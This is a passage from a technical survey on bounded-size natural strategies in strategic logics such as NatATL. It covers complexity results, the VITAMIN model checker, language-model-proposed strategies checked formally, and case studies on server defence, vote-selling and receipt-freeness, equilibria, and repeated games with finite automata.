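The result for deterministic strategies with recall may not hold when k varies. The algorithm in the proof guesses the coalition's strategies, which leaves a problem where only the opponents and chance act. It then solves this problem in time polynomial in the problem's size. With recall, the problem also has to track the automata for the rules, so its size can be exponential in k. Even checking one given strategy with recall can require deciding whether a regular expression matches every possible history, which is PSPACE-complete.

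### Models described by variables

All these figures relate the check's computing needs to the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the length of the compact description that engineers write. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) use the length of that description instead. They cite an older result by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge that checking plain ATL with perfect information, which takes polynomial time in the number of states, is EXP-complete on compact descriptions and so takes exponential time in their length.

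He and colleagues show that for memoryless strategies under imperfect information, the complexity rises from Δ₂ᴾ to P^NEXP-complete. A P^NEXP algorithm runs in polynomial time but can call a solver for problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The solutions are this long because a memoryless strategy for a system with n yes-or-no variables is a table that may need 2ⁿ entries. This result corrects an earlier paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had placed the problem in NEXP.

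They do not consider natural strategies, but a limit on strategy size should help with compact descriptions even under perfect information. A rule list with k symbols stays the same length however many states the description produces. A checker can guess the list, add it to the description as a constraint on the coalition's actions, and check whether every remaining path satisfies the goal. Polynomial memory is enough for this, whereas plain ATL on the same description is EXP-complete. Researchers generally believe, but have not proved, that some problems in EXP cannot be solved with polynomial memory.

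### VITAMIN

*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) describes the first implementation, which enumerates strategies explicitly. It adds NatATL to VITAMIN, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. The module generates the smallest strategies first and moves to larger ones only if these fail, so when a strategy passes, no smaller strategy would pass. The user gets that strategy together with the verdict.

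In their tests on a laptop, response times stayed steady as the number of states grew, even into the millions, but rose quickly with the bound k and the number of agents in the coalition. They advise keeping k to 10 or less for a single agent, and lower for coalitions. When a strategy existed, the tool typically found it at a small size. Negative answers took longest because the tool has to check every candidate up to the bound.

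Aruta and colleagues therefore run plain ATL first. Every natural strategy is also an ordinary strategy, so if ATL finds none, no natural one exists and the tool can stop. This check doesn't rule out every case that lacks a natural strategy. In the soccer game, the attacker can score under ATL, but no memoryless natural strategy of any size achieves this, and the tool would still try every list up to the bound. Going through behaviours would be quicker here, since four combinations of labels and four actions allow at most 256.

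They also tested the module by comparing its verdicts with ATL's in nearly a thousand cases. The comparison can expose a wrong "true", because NatATL can never be true where ATL is false. It is a weaker test of a "false", because NatATL can be correctly false where ATL is true, as in the soccer game, and a bug that misses a strategy produces the same pair of verdicts.

For strategies with recall, VITAMIN unrolls the model into a tree of possible histories, which Aruta and colleagues cut off at height 5 in their tests to keep response times short. That is far fewer steps than the theory requires to guarantee a correct answer. A tree of this height cannot represent the strategy that reacts to a warning light from 20 steps ago, and it leaves out any safety violation that first occurs at step 10. A positive verdict on an "always" property with recall therefore needs a separate argument that nothing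 relevant happens after the cutoff.

### Letting a language model propose strategies

Checking a candidate strategy takes much less computation than finding a good one, so a program that guesses well can propose candidates for a checker to test. In June 2026, Aruta and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B for this. The model receives the game, the coalition, the goal and the bound, and returns a list of rules for each agent. A first program rejects answers with the wrong format or unknown actions. VITAMIN then checks that the strategy is within the bound, uses only available actions and achieves the goal on every path. If the strategy fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again.

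To test this, the researchers built a collection of 4,211 instances. Five experts wrote the initial games by hand. The researchers then created variants by renaming agents and actions, changing the bounds, redirecting transitions and adding agents that interfere. They kept all variants of a game together in either the development set or the evaluation set.

The reported accuracy of 92% is based on 1,411 of these instances, with 41 false positives and 72 false negatives. It excludes another 51 instances with unusable output, for instance because the output reached the 8,192-token limit. Counting those as failures lowers the accuracy to about 89%.

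A false positive is a proposed strategy that VITAMIN rejected, so it wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer. When the language model proposes no strategy, a plain ATL check decides whether it was right. If a strategy of any length exists, the case counts as a false negative, even though the language model may have been right that none exists within the bound. The 92% therefore does not measure how often the method answers the NatATL question correctly.

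Aruta and colleagues compare their method with NatSTV, an older tool that searches exhaustively:

| Tool | States | Agents in coalition | Bound k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | about 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | about 313 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
| Language model with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | about 70 s |
| Language model with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | about 200 s |

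Raising the bound k makes an exhaustive search harder because it has more candidates to try. It makes the language model's task easier, because the model tries only a few candidates and may now use longer strategies as well as all those allowed before. Succeeding at a bound of 100 is therefore more impressive for an exhaustive search than for a language model.

The tools also differ in what a negative result shows. If VITAMIN accepts a strategy, that proves the ability claim for the model being checked, because the check covers every path the opponents can bring about. The proof depends on the checker and that model being correct, but not on the language model's reliability. If the language model finds no winning strategy, only the few lists it proposed have failed. At k = 10, even the ticket machine's vocabulary allows hundreds of billions of others, and one of them may win.

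The method can therefore prove that a customer can get a ticket, but not that a voter and a briber have no vote-selling scheme of 50 symbols or fewer. Ruling one out requires an exhaustive search up to that bound or a proof that covers all strategies at once. A check in plain ATL provides such a proof if the pair has no strategy of any kind. If the pair does have one, the language model's failure to find a short scheme does not prove that every working scheme is longer than 50 symbols.

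## Finding whose strategies the proof restricts

The formulas for the customer's ticket and the briber's vote-selling scheme both have a bound k, but it restricts the customer in the first and the attackers in the second. If the customer has a strategy within the bound, it works however cleverly everyone else behaves. But showing that the voter and the briber have no scheme of size 50 or less doesn't rule out one of size 51.

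### Why a defender's ability survives a stronger opponent

In ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ, the bound k limits only coalition A's strategies. Suppose a server's defence program has a natural strategy s of size at most k that keeps intruders out. The outcome set out(q, s) contains every path on which the program follows s while the other agents take any available actions, and all of these paths satisfy the goal. An intruder may have a million rules, unlimited memory, random numbers and a copy of s, but it still takes some available action at each step, so the resulting path is already in out(q, s) and the intruder stays out. Jamroga and colleagues call this "surely winning", because the strategy has to work even against accidental behaviour.

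The argument covers only opponents that act within the model. If the model has no action for cutting the power, the proof does not cover an intruder who can do so, whatever the value of k. The guarantee also depends on the defender carrying out a winning strategy, since the formula only means that one exists.

The negation ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩≤k γ means that every strategy of B with size at most k fails on at least one path. A strategy of size k + 1 may still succeed. For example, a strategy of size 5 guarantees a ticket from the ticket machine, but no strategy of size 4 or less does. If getting a ticket were an attack, a check at k = 4 would have classified the machine as secure.

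Both verdicts follow from how a set of strategies T relates to a smaller set S within it. Any strategy in S that works is also in T. But if every strategy in S fails, T may still contain one that works. So it is safe to restrict the strategies that a claim asserts to exist, but not those that it rules out.

An inability claim can also be true even when attacks usually succeed, because a strategy counts as failing if it fails on a single path. Plain ATL has the same weakness. For example, a fraudster whose message fools nine recipients out of ten counts as having no strategy, because any recipient might ignore the message.

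### How the verdict changes with the bound

For k ≤ m, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ implies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤m γ, because a strategy of size at most k also has size at most m and its outcome set stays the same. This property, called monotonicity, also means that if no strategy of size at most m works, none of size at most k does either. For a given model, state and goal, the ability claim is therefore either false at every size or true from some size onward.

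Jamroga and colleagues use this threshold to grade systems. A game has level k for a player who can win with a strategy of size k but not with one of size k − 1. They define an election's level of coercion resistance similarly, as the size of the smallest vote-selling scheme. Aruta and colleagues relied on monotonicity when they added solvable cases to their benchmark. They raised bounds but did not lower them, since lowering a bound can exclude the only winning strategy.

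Even if the claim is false at every size, the coalition may still have a strategy that no rule list can express. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2021), in *How to Measure Usable Security*, write the unrestricted ATL operator as NatATL with an infinite bound. This is correct only if the labels distinguish all the states in which the coalition needs to act differently, and the labels in the soccer game do not.

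### Claims inside other claims

When one ability claim contains another, the bounds can pull in different directions. Consider a formula about an administrator and an intruder:

⟨⟨admin⟩⟩≤10 F ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≤20 F breach

It means that the administrator can bring the system into a state from which no intruder strategy of size 20 or less can force a breach. The administrator can do this whatever the intruder does, even if the intruder follows a much larger strategy. But from that state, an intruder with a strategy of size 21 may still be able to force a breach.

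Raising the bound k in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k cannot make a true formula false if the operator is under an even number of negations, but it can if the number is odd. The left side of an implication counts as one negation. The count matters because only negation can turn a true formula false when the statement inside it becomes true in more states. "And", "or" and the temporal operators preserve truth in that case, and so does ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k, because a strategy that achieved the old goal also achieves a weaker one.

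In the example, the administrator's operator is under no negation and the intruder's is under one. The formula ¬⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩≤20 F ¬⟨⟨admin⟩⟩≤10 F restored means that the intruder has no short strategy for forcing a state from which the administrator has no short strategy for restoring the system. Here the administrator's operator is under two negations, so a more capable administrator cannot break the guarantee. A more capable intruder still can, because the intruder's operator is under only one.

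In the 2021 article, Jamroga and colleagues give a nested requirement with no such weakness, A G (check_failed → ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩≤k F error), where A stands for "on all paths". The formula means that whenever the check of a recorded vote fails, the voter can report an error with a strategy of size at most k. The bound restricts only the voter, whom the requirement protects.

Nesting also lets an agent choose a new strategy at each operator. A nested ability claim can therefore be true even if the agent, like the robber at the bank entrance, has no single plan to follow from start to finish.

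### Claims about every opponent up to a given size

The natural strategy logic in *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* can limit the size of both sides' strategies at once, which NatATL cannot do, because it names strategies explicitly. Its formulas can contain ∃s≤k, "there is a strategy s of size at most k", and ∀s≤k, "for every strategy s of size at most k". Another operator assigns a named strategy to an agent. The same notation can express an equilibrium in which no player gains by switching to another strategy of size at most k.

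One of the paper's examples is ∃s₂≤2 ∀s₁≤1 (1, s₁)(2, s₂) F win, which means agent 2 has a strategy of size at most 2 that wins against every agent 1 strategy of size at most 1. Agent 1 moves first, to one of five states. Agent 2 has to answer with one action in the three states labeled p and with another in the other two. Agent 2's winning strategy has two rules, one for p and one for everything else.

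The limit on agent 1 makes no difference in this game, because only agent 1's first move affects the result and agent 1 can make any of the five possible moves with a one-symbol list, "always take this action". Agent 2 would therefore also beat an unlimited opponent.

A slightly different example gives the opposite result. Suppose an alarm's battery lasts one hour, and each hour a thief either waits or breaks in. A thief limited to strategies of size at most 1 can only wait every hour, which steals nothing, or break in every hour, which sets off the alarm. The shop is safe from such a thief, but the size-2 strategy "if the battery is dead, break in; otherwise wait" succeeds. The NatATL formula ⟨⟨alarm⟩⟩≤1 G ¬stolen is false from the start, because the alarm's outcome set includes a path where the thief breaks in after the first hour.

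The logic also allows numerical values between −1 and 1, for instance to express an advertiser's profit. "There is" takes the highest value over the permitted strategies, and "for every" takes the lowest. A worst case computed only over opponents' strategies of size at most k can therefore be better than the true worst case, but never worse.

| Claim | What a positive verdict establishes | If players can use longer strategies |
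|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨defender⟩⟩≤k γ | The defender has a strategy of size at most k for γ | Still true |
| ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩≤k γ | No attacker strategy of size at most k ensures γ | May be false at k + 1 |
| ∃s≤m ∀t≤k γ | One defender strategy of size at most m achieves γ against every attacker strategy of size at most k | May be false if the attacker has size k + 1 |
| ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩≤k γ | An attack of size at most k exists | Still true |
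| ¬⟨⟨defender⟩⟩≤k γ | No defence of size at most k works | A longer defence may work |
| ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩γ | No attacker strategy of any length ensures γ | Still true |

### Two limited defenders against an unlimited attacker

The ability claim in the cybersecurity case in *ATL*AS* is about two automated defenders, who protect five servers against one attacker. The attacker can scan a server for weaknesses, exploit one to gain user access, and then escalate to administrator access. The defenders can monitor a server, remove a malicious process, or restore the whole server from a clean image. Each of their actions uses part of a shared budget.

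A fixed heuristic limits the defenders. A defender monitoring a server sees six yes-or-no flags that record suspicious events. The heuristic turns these into a suspicion level of 0, 1 or 2, which determines the actions the defender may take on that server. The researchers tried four heuristics and searched for the smallest budget, between 1 and 20, with which the defenders could still guarantee their goal after ten steps.

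| Heuristic | How it sets the level of suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Normalised sum of weighted flags | 10 |
| Aggressive | Highest level at the first critical flag | 12 |
| Conservative | Sum of weighted flags against two thresholds | 14 |
| Diversity | Number of different kinds of flag | 14 |

The attacker may use any strategy, with full memory of the play. Within the model, a budget of 10 is therefore enough against every attack, including one by someone who knows the heuristic. The guarantee would still hold if the defenders had more freedom than the heuristic allows, because they could still do what they do now.

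However, the defenders may already have too much freedom. The check is undecidable when agents have imperfect information and full recall, so the study assumes that everyone sees the whole state. The heuristic prevents a defender from restoring a server without evidence, but the defender can still use the attacker's position to choose among the permitted actions. Real defenders cannot see that position, so they may need a larger budget than 10.

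The goal is also weaker than it looks. The formula is ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩ F G ¬compromised₁, "eventually, server 1 is never compromised again". The study uses paths of fixed length, and on a finite path this is true exactly when server 1 is not compromised in the last state. The formula therefore still holds if an attacker takes over the server, copies the data and loses access before the end, even though the data is no longer confidential. The formula also covers only server 1, although the study describes the property as covering all five servers. Because the defenders share one budget, being able to protect each server separately would not mean they can protect all five at once.

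The researchers also ran the check from the attacker's side, with the formula ⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩ F G compromised₁. The formula contains no bound, but the heuristic is part of the model, so it still limits the defenders. If the formula is true, the attacker can beat every defender that obeys the heuristic, but a defender with more options might stop the attack. An analyst therefore has to check both the formula and the actions the model makes available to find out whose strategies a proof restricts.

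### Vote selling and receipts

For vote buying, the bound falls on the attackers. Jamroga and colleagues propose the requirement

¬⟨⟨voter, coercer⟩⟩≤50 G (voted → A F paid),

where *voted* means that the voter has chosen the candidate the coercer wants.

Taken literally, this formula rejects almost every election. The voter and the coercer can make "whenever she has voted for the candidate, payment follows" true by having her never vote for that candidate. If both can always stay idle, two symbols are enough to do this. The inner operator A causes a different problem because it covers all paths of the model, including those on which the coercer breaks the deal. The formula therefore counts a vote as sold only if the coercer can no longer stop the payment after the vote is cast. A better goal would require her to vote for the candidate and would let the coercer's own strategy provide the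 payment.

A coercer will normally pay only for a vote that he can confirm, so the literature concentrates on what he can learn. A voting system has receipt-freeness if voters cannot prove how they voted. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, express this with the operator K, for "the coercer knows that". For each candidate i, the voter and the coercer must have no strategy of size at most k for the goal

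G (end → (K voted_i ∨ K ¬voted_i)).

This has the same loophole, because the pair can achieve the goal by never reaching the end of the election. The 2021 version replaces it with F (end ∧ (K voted_i ∨ K ¬voted_i)), so the election has to end with the coercer knowing whether voted_i is true. A variant covers a coercer who only needs to detect disobedience. Jamroga and colleagues present these formulas as tentative and left them out of the case study to avoid the difficulties of combining knowledge with strategies.

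They also distinguish three levels of a requirement. At the temporal level, it must hold on every path. At the strategic level, the relevant agents must have, or must lack, a strategy of any kind. The graded level adds the bound k. For a voter's ability to verify her vote, the graded version is stronger than the strategic one, because the strategy must also be short. For receipt-freeness, the graded version is the weakest of the three, because it permits long attacks. They recommend this version for systems that are already open to attack, to distinguish those that only a complicated attack can break from those that a simple one can, which is a more modest use than treating k = 50 as protection.

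Cryptographers define coercion resistance differently. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) uses a definition by Küsters and colleagues in which the coercer wants the voter to run a dummy strategy that blindly follows his instructions. The election is coercion-resistant if the voter has a single counter-strategy that, against every adversary, achieves her own goal with very high probability and is hardly distinguishable from obedience to the coercer. The guarantee is about what the voter is able to do, so any limit on how complicated her counter-strategy may be would make it stronger.

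Limiting the coercer would weaken the definition of coercion resistance. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) defines receipt-freeness this way, as coercion resistance against coercers who cannot send messages to the voter. Every coercion-resistant system is therefore receipt-free, since a defence against all coercers also works against these. The paper notes that one could weaken the definition further by considering only a fixed class of coercion strategies. Strategies of at most k symbols would be one such class.

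### How large the strategies are in a real voting system

The 2020 study applies natural strategies to vVote, which the Australian state of Victoria used in its 2014 election for remote voters and voters with disabilities. vVote implements the Prêt à Voter protocol. Each ballot lists the candidates in random order on the left and has the boxes and a code for that order on the right. The voter marks her choice, destroys the left side and keeps a copy of the right side as a receipt. After the election, she can compare the receipt with an entry on a public web bulletin board. The receipt doesn't reveal her choice because the list of candidates was on the side she destroyed.

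Jamroga and colleagues wrote four strategies for the voter, which differ in her goal and in how finely the model describes her last check. The published sizes of all four are larger than necessary because the strategies join conditions with "or". For example, the rule "if the ballot check passed or failed, or you are outside, move on" has five symbols. Splitting it into three rules, one per condition, removes both "or"s and leaves three symbols, because the measure doesn't count the repeated action.

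| What the voter does | Published size | Size after splitting each "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the procedure, with the last check as one action | 15 | 12 |
| Also makes two optional checks | 21 | 17 |
| Compares serial number and preferences as two actions | 17 | 14 |
| Compares them symbol by symbol | 29 | 24 |

The voter's behaviour is much the same in the first, third and fourth rows, but the size rises from 15 to 17 to 29 as the model becomes more detailed. The size also does not reflect everything that makes the task tiring. With a serial number of n symbols and m candidates, the symbol-by-symbol check takes 2n + 2m + 11 steps. For five candidates, it takes 25 steps with a two-symbol serial number and 41 with a ten-symbol one, but the list has size 29 in both cases because its rules use counters. For this reason, Jamroga and colleagues treat time separately from size.

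They confirmed the four strategies by pruning the model to each one in turn and verifying it with UPPAAL, a model checker that has no operators for strategies or knowledge. This took a few seconds at most. The result is a claim about what voters can do, so it holds however the modelled voting equipment behaves. It doesn't mean that voters will make the check, and the 2021 article cites preliminary evidence that often few do.

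The goal must also be worded carefully. The first version, "the check succeeds or the voter reports an error", was true even if the voter could report an error without checking anything. The researchers replaced it with "the check succeeds or fails". The first strategy doesn't need its last step to meet this goal, which reduces its size from the published figure to 12.

The study also lists three strategies for the coercer, with published sizes of 16, 6 and 7. It gives no formal goal for them, and the UPPAAL check covered only the voter's strategies. The longest has the coercer demand a vote for his candidate, ask to see the vote, and punish the voter if she refuses to show it or chose someone else. Its conditions repeat facts that the order of the rules already guarantees. The same behaviour needs only half as many symbols:

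1. if you have not made the demand, make it;
2. if you have not asked to see the vote, ask;
3. if you have punished the voter, idle;
4. if the vote is for someone else, punish;
5. if the voter does not show the vote, punish;
6. if ⊤, idle.

The two negated conditions have two symbols each and the other four have one each, for a total of 8. This total includes the final default rule, which the published lists leave out.

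| Coercer's plan | Published size | Size of a shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, ask, punish | 16 | 8 |
| Infect the voting machine and replace the vote | 6 | 3 |
| Infect the machine, demand, punish if it shows another vote | 7 | 6 |

Finding a shorter list for the voter shows that the task is easier than it seemed, but finding one for the coercer can invalidate a security claim. Someone who thought the simplest attack had size 6 might certify the election against attacks of size 5 or less, although a coercer can replace the vote with a list of size 3.

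These small numbers also depend on how detailed the model is. Infecting a voting machine is a single action in the model, whereas the voter's last check can take dozens of actions. If the model described the break-in step by step, the attack would need a longer list, and an inability claim that is false at k = 6 might become true even though the machine was no safer. Comparing two systems by attack size therefore makes sense only if both models describe the attacker's work in equal detail.

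In 2021, Jamroga and colleagues split the opponent into a coercer, who deals with the voter, and an intruder, who infects the machine and passes on what it learns. They concluded that the coercer can succeed only by working with either the voter or the intruder. An analyst who checks only what the coercer can do alone would miss both attacks, whatever the bound on strategy complexity.

### When software writes and carries out the plan

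The argument that complicated schemes are harmless assumes that ordinary voters have to devise, remember and trust them. Devising a scheme is the easiest of these tasks to hand to someone else, because a coercer needs to find one only once, perhaps with a language model's help, and can then use it with thousands of voters.

Software can also remember a strategy for the voter. If a phone app follows the play and displays her next action, her own strategy is a list of rules of the form "if the app shows this action, take it". With ten possible actions, she needs nine one-symbol conditions and a default, so her list has size 10 even if the app uses a plan of a million symbols. In the 2021 article, Jamroga and colleagues note that a voting system's interface can reduce the mental effort of verification by giving hints. A coercer's app would reduce the effort of selling a vote in the same way.

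The result then depends on how the analyst models the app. If the app is a member of the coalition, its rules count towards k, and a limit of 50 excludes plans that any phone could run. If its program is part of the model, the coalition needs only the voter's short list and the coercer's part, so the check may find a sale that it would otherwise have missed. If the analyst leaves the app out, the proof covers only people who act without one. The cryptographic definition avoids this choice because its dummy strategy already has the voter only pass on messages and obey.

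Trust is harder to automate, but it has little to do with the number of symbols. A voter may distrust a coercer whose scheme has three rules but accept a very complicated scheme if a third party holds the money and releases it automatically. If distrust protects an election, the model should let the coercer break the promise, whatever the value of k.

The same technology can help the voter verify her vote. An app can compare the receipt with the bulletin board, so she doesn't have to carry out the 29-symbol strategy herself. The proof that she can verify her vote remains valid because she could still use that strategy. But if she relies on the app, the model has to include it. Malicious software could report a match where there is none, so the analyst needs to treat the app as an opponent unless there is separate evidence that it is honest.

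The bound still measures the effort of a person who has no such help. This is useful for choosing between two designs of the verification procedure, provided that both models use the same labels and level of detail. The bound can also matter for security if voters have no device or outside contact in the polling booth and must carry out part of the scheme from memory. The relevant number is then the size of the voter's own list of rules inside the booth, whereas NatATL's k is the total for the coalition, including rules that the coercer can leave to a computer.

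## Stability claims when every player is limited

The claims so far concern a coalition playing against everyone else. In an auction, a market or a network protocol, each agent has its own goal, and the designer wants to know whether the agents will behave as the design requires. The usual test is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Rational verification is the branch of model checking that examines a system's behaviour in its equilibria instead of on all its paths.

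### Equilibrium under a bound

Jamroga and colleagues turn a concurrent game structure into a game by adding a starting state and giving each player a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single paths. A profile consists of one natural strategy per player. The strategies are deterministic, so a profile produces exactly one path, and a player wins if that path satisfies its goal and loses otherwise. The profile is a Nash equilibrium under bound k if no losing player could win by switching to another strategy of size at most k.

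Some games have no such equilibrium. In one of their examples, an established company and a newcomer each choose one of two product designs. The established company wins if the products look different, and the newcomer wins if they look alike. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other design.

A low bound can make this game look stable. Suppose the newcomer has to register before it can choose a design, and the established company also wins if the newcomer never chooses one. With k = 1, the newcomer can only repeat one action, so it either registers forever or keeps trying to choose a design without having registered. It loses either way and can't improve by switching, so every profile is an equilibrium. With k = 2, it can use the strategy "at the start, register; otherwise choose the first design", and the game again has no equilibrium.

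For a given profile, raising the bound only adds ways to deviate. A profile that is stable at k = 50 is therefore stable against smaller deviations, but it may fail at 51. In the previous section's example of the alarm with a one-hour battery, a thief who always waits is in equilibrium with the alarm at k = 1, but at k = 2 he gains by breaking in after the battery dies.

For this kind of equilibrium, only a player that misses its goal can gain by changing strategy, so a profile in which every player achieves its goal is stable at every bound. A profile is also stable if the players that miss their goals could not achieve them with any other strategy. In one version of the ticket machine, the customer wants a ticket without paying, but every path to a ticket includes a payment. Any profile in which the machine achieves its goal is therefore stable, no matter how complex the customer's strategies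 can be.

When the other players use memoryless strategies, an analyst can test for this directly by fixing those strategies in the model, leaving the loser free, and checking whether any remaining path satisfies the loser's goal. If none does, no strategy of any length would help the loser, and the guarantee no longer depends on k. But the test covers only one player at a time, so two losers who switch together may both gain.

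### What the restriction saves

An algorithm can refute a claimed equilibrium by following the profile's single path, identifying the players who lose, guessing a better strategy for one of them, and following the new path. Deciding whether a given profile is an equilibrium is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose negative answers have short proofs that are quick to check. To find an equilibrium, the algorithm must guess a profile and then establish that every deviation fails. This "there is … such that for every …" pattern puts the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level is NP. Π₂ᴾ reverses the order, with "for every" first.

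| Question | Memoryless natural strategies | Natural strategies with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is this profile an equilibrium? | coNP-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| Does the game have an equilibrium? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| Does a given player win in some equilibrium? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| Does a given player win in every equilibrium? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| Can a coalition win whatever the others do? | PSPACE-complete | in EXPSPACE |

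With recall and a fixed k, all five problems are in PSPACE. Jamroga and colleagues compare their results with doubly exponential time for players with full recall and unrestricted strategies. For memoryless players, much of the reduction in complexity comes from giving up recall rather than from keeping the lists short, because an algorithm can guess and check ordinary memoryless strategies in the same way if the model represents each state explicitly.

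In the memoryless column, the problem in the last row of the table is harder than the others because a strategy that must win against everything the other players might do has to satisfy an LTL goal on many paths at once. An equilibrium check, which examines one path per profile and one per deviation, takes less computation partly because it guarantees less.

In the definition, a deviating player may use up to k symbols, but the algorithm that guesses a profile divides k symbols among all the players. Jamroga and colleagues mention a version with a separate bound for each player, which would suit a market with one sophisticated firm. They conjecture that this version has the same complexity but do not pursue it.

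*Theory and Practice of Natural Strategy Checking in Concurrent Games* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) extends the memoryless results to imperfect information, where deviations, like the original strategies, must treat indistinguishable states alike. The upper limits in the table stay the same. The paper does not prove matching lower limits, but those for perfect information should carry over, since perfect information is a special case of imperfect information.

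Their tool generates strategy profiles, prunes the model to each one, and looks for profitable deviations. It accepts only goals without nested temporal operators, which excludes goals such as "from some point on, prices never change again". It tries strategy sizes from 1 to k in turn. An equilibrium confirmed at size 3 may fail at size 4, which cannot happen with an ability claim, so a user needs to check the bound that the tool records with its answer.

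### The advantage a player needs in a repeated game

In the examples above, one more symbol is enough to upset an equilibrium. Game theorists have found that a player in a repeated game may need an enormous advantage to do so.

In this model, two players repeat a small game many times, and each uses a finite automaton to play. The automaton works like the transducers described earlier, except that it reads the opponent's last action instead of the state of the game. Its size is again the number of internal states. Each player may choose its automaton at random before play starts, and the player's overall payoff is its average payoff per round.

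A simple case is odds and evens. Both players choose 0 or 1, and the second player wins a point from the first if the choices match and loses a point to the first if they don't. Each can break even on average by choosing at random, so the value of the game is 0. A second player who could predict the first would win every round.

Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, asked how many states this takes. Let V(n, m) be the value of the repeated game to the first player when the first has n states and the second has m. He proved two results for all two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

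- If m is at least n and (ln m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, V(n, m) tends to the value of a single round.
- If m is at least n times the number of n-state automata, V(n, m) is what the first player could secure if it had to announce each move in advance.

The first result covers every polynomial advantage, such as m = n¹⁰. To prove it, Ben-Porath has the first player draw n random actions and repeat them forever, which takes n states. The second player's automaton starts each repetition in one of its m states. From any given state, its play against the drawn sequence is no better than guessing, and the chance that it does much better than the value over n rounds shrinks exponentially with n. The sum of these chances over all m starting states is still tiny unless m is itself exponential in n.

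For example, suppose the first player has 1,000 states and the second has a million. In odds and evens, the chance that the second player wins more than 60% of the rounds in one repetition from a given starting state is below 2.1 in a billion, by a standard bound on sums of coin flips. The chance that this happens for at least one of the million starting states is below 0.3%. The smaller player therefore still wins at least about 40% of the rounds on average.

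This defence depends on secrecy, because an opponent that knows which sequence the first player drew needs only n states to replay it and win every round. A bidder that publishes its program does not have this protection, and neither do players in an equilibrium where nobody randomises.

The second result uses an automaton that works through a list of possible n-state opponents. It plays the best reply to the first one, moves to the next when the opponent does something unexpected, and eventually reaches a reply that works. For odds and evens, *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a much smaller automaton than this one that wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent. Its number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n, and no automaton with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can do the same.

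The case n = 10 shows the reason for the lower limit. Some opponents cycle through ten states for as long as they keep losing, playing a fixed pattern of ten bits. To win forever against such an opponent, an automaton has to enter a cycle that plays the same pattern. There are 99 such patterns, counting rotations of a pattern as one and excluding those that repeat a shorter pattern. Each needs a separate cycle of at least ten states, so an automaton that beats all these opponents needs at least 990. Makarov's construction needs fewer than a billion states, whereas the method based on Ben-Porath's proof needs about 10²⁵.

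Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, studied the threshold for players who may choose their automata at random. With slightly more than 2ⁿ states, say 2.001ⁿ, the larger player's average payoff approaches that of winning every round. With 1.999ⁿ states, the payoff falls only slightly short of this, so the player's advantage does not appear suddenly at 2ⁿ.

As with the warning-light strategy, an exponential number of states can require little hardware. 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, can represent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A program can use that much storage to record one full repetition of a 1,000-move sequence and then play it back. The results are therefore reassuring when the number of states is what actually limits the players, but they give little protection against an ordinary computer.

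Such a computer still needs time to learn. Neyman and Spencer report that an unlimited player can exploit an n-state opponent almost fully if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. They also cite a conjecture that the unlimited player gains almost nothing if the number grows more slowly. For n = 1,000, n log₂ n is about 10,000 rounds, which an online market can complete in a day, although these results are asymptotic and don't give the exact number needed.

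### Players who remember only recent rounds

*Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies* (Lehrer, 1988) proves a parallel result for players who choose each action based on a fixed number of recent rounds. If the first player remembers n rounds, the second remembers m, and (log m)/n tends to 0, the first player can secure at least the value of the game played once, in the limit.

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a proof that reuses the random sequence. For a player who remembers n rounds, the sequence can now be much longer than n, as long as no stretch of n actions occurs twice in it, because the player can then work out its position from the last n actions. If a player remembers 40 rounds and draws a cycle of 10,000 coin flips, the chance that any stretch of 40 occurs twice is about 1 in 22,000. An opponent who remembers 100 rounds can be in at most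 4¹⁰⁰ situations, far too few to prepare for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible cycles. The opponent also cannot learn the cycle during play, because it forgets the beginning long before the cycle repeats.

The advantage needed is exponential whether memory is measured in rounds recalled or in automaton states, but an exponential advantage in recall can be much larger. A player who remembers m rounds of odds and evens may need an automaton with 4ᵐ states, so an exponential advantage in recall can be a doubly exponential advantage in states.

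### Limits that create cooperation

Limits on players can also create equilibria that unlimited players would not have. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma played for 100 rounds, where both players know the number of rounds. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the last round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Cooperation in round 99 therefore cannot be rewarded in round 100, so defecting is better in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so unlimited players defect throughout in every equilibrium.

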